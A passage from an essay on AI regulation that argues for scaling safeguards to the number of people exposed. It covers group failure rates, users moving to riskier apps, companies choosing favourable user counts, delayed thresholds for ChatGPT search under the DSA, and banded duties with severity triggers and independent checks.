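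A regulator can avoid that result by never letting small losses outweigh grave ones. The number of people harmed still matters when the harms are similarly grave. The faulty update that denied benefits to 3,024 applicants was worse than the scattered errors that denied them to 252, so it would have justified more spending on prevention.

People who think in terms of rights may object even to this, because someone wrongly refused a benefit is entitled to a correction whether or not anyone else was refused. They are right about remedies, and their view agrees with the result for safeguards without a fixed cost. But it doesn't show that the number of people affected is irrelevant when an office has to choose which of two faults to repair first. Some protections should have no threshold. The July amendment, for example, bans AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their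 consent, regardless of how many users the systems have.

Headcounts also don't show who bears the risk. For example, all the office's wrongful denials could fall on people with irregular income. An AI regulator could adapt the individual limit in American launch rules by setting a maximum failure rate for the worst-affected group, whatever its size. Article 27 already requires deployers to identify the groups, so only the rate and the number of people are missing.

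The regulator would also have to choose the right groups. China's rules give special protection to minors and older people. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for judging vulnerability by age alone and propose adding mental state. Without that change, a lonely 45-year-old in crisis gets none of these special protections.

### Whether stricter rules reduce harm

The second premise can fail if people leave the regulated service. Suppose new safeguards halve the risk for users who stay with a large chatbot, but a fifth of its users find them annoying and move to small apps with three times the original risk. Total expected harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, the same as before. A basic set of safeguards for small services, such as China's assessment before launch, would reduce this problem.

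Assessments and audits also help only if the company changes its product. Almost three years of heavy public criticism did not stop Robodebt. Nobody can yet measure what the DSA's strictest duties do for chatbot users, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

Small deployers have a reasonable complaint about fixed costs, which the third premise allows for. A £500,000 audit could cost a council more than the assistant itself. But if fifty councils use the same product, the supplier can commission one audit at £10,000 per council. The decision about a shared safeguard should count everyone the shared model reaches, so having few local users is a weak reason to go without it.

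### Favourable counts and late thresholds

Companies usually supply the counts that decide their own duties, which gives them a reason to choose a favourable definition. Suppose 130,000 people open a companion app each month but only 85,000 send a message. The app exceeds China's monthly threshold if opening it counts as use, but not if only sending a message does. The company could stay under the other limit, one million registered users, by deleting dormant accounts. Even an honest count can leave people out, as OpenAI's count of search users does.

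A threshold can also take effect late. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, about 8% below the threshold. By October, OpenAI was reporting about 120 million, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. The Commission hoped to decide on designation by the end of March 2026 but took until the end of August.

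Averaging over six months adds to the delay. If the number of search users rose steadily between those two reports, it passed 45 million in about January 2025, in the middle of the period that averaged 41.3 million. The extra duties would then start about two years after the service became large enough to justify them, and in that time its reported audience more than quadrupled.

Part of the delay came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was, and faster counting wouldn't have shortened that part. But a regulator could use the latest month's count instead of a six-month average when a service is growing quickly, and apply the simplest duties while it settles the legal category.

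### Bands, severity triggers and independent checks

Broad bands would make the exact count less important. Drone regulators use tenfold bands of population density, and an AI regulator could use even wider ones. In this illustration, each level keeps the safeguards of the levels above it in the table:

| People exposed in a year | Safeguards added |
|---|---|
| Any number | Human review of contested decisions, compensation, a record of the model version behind each output |
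| 10,000 | A written exposure estimate, tests for each affected group, staged updates |
| 1 million | An independent audit of the count and the test results |
| 100 million | Published exposure by country and age group, data access for researchers |

A separate severity trigger would move a system up one level if a failure could kill someone or make them lose their home or freedom. The benefits office's latest estimate of 103,000 to 156,000 people falls entirely within the second level. Because a wrongful denial can lead to eviction, the trigger would move the office up to the third level, where it would need an audit. The office could share the cost of the audit with other offices that use the same assistant.

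Crossing the edge of a band adds a few duties instead of all of them. Errors in the count also matter less. If systems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a hundredfold band, a count that is double the true number puts only about one system in seven in the wrong band. Companies would have less to gain from a favourable definition, though a provider just above an edge would still have a reason to look for one.

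An independent check could catch the larger distortions. Under the DSA, the Commission can rely on information other than the company's own count, and a survey could provide it. If a service has 41.3 million users among 450 million Europeans, a random sample of 10,000 people would estimate the total to within about 2.6 million, enough to distinguish it from 45 million. A survey works only if people know which service they used, so it suits ChatGPT better than a model hidden inside a bank's software. For hidden models, an auditor would have to go through the provider's customers.

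Chinese provincial officials already review providers' reports every year and can inspect a company that has failed to carry out an assessment. But the rules' own fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and that maximum applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large provider could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to count its users properly, although officials can also order a serious offender to stop the service.

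A regulator could give providers a better reason to count exposed people by assuming the highest plausible number until they produce evidence for a lower one. If a provider's records are consistent with anything from 600,000 to 3 million people, it would have to meet the duties that apply at 3 million until it showed that the total was below a million.
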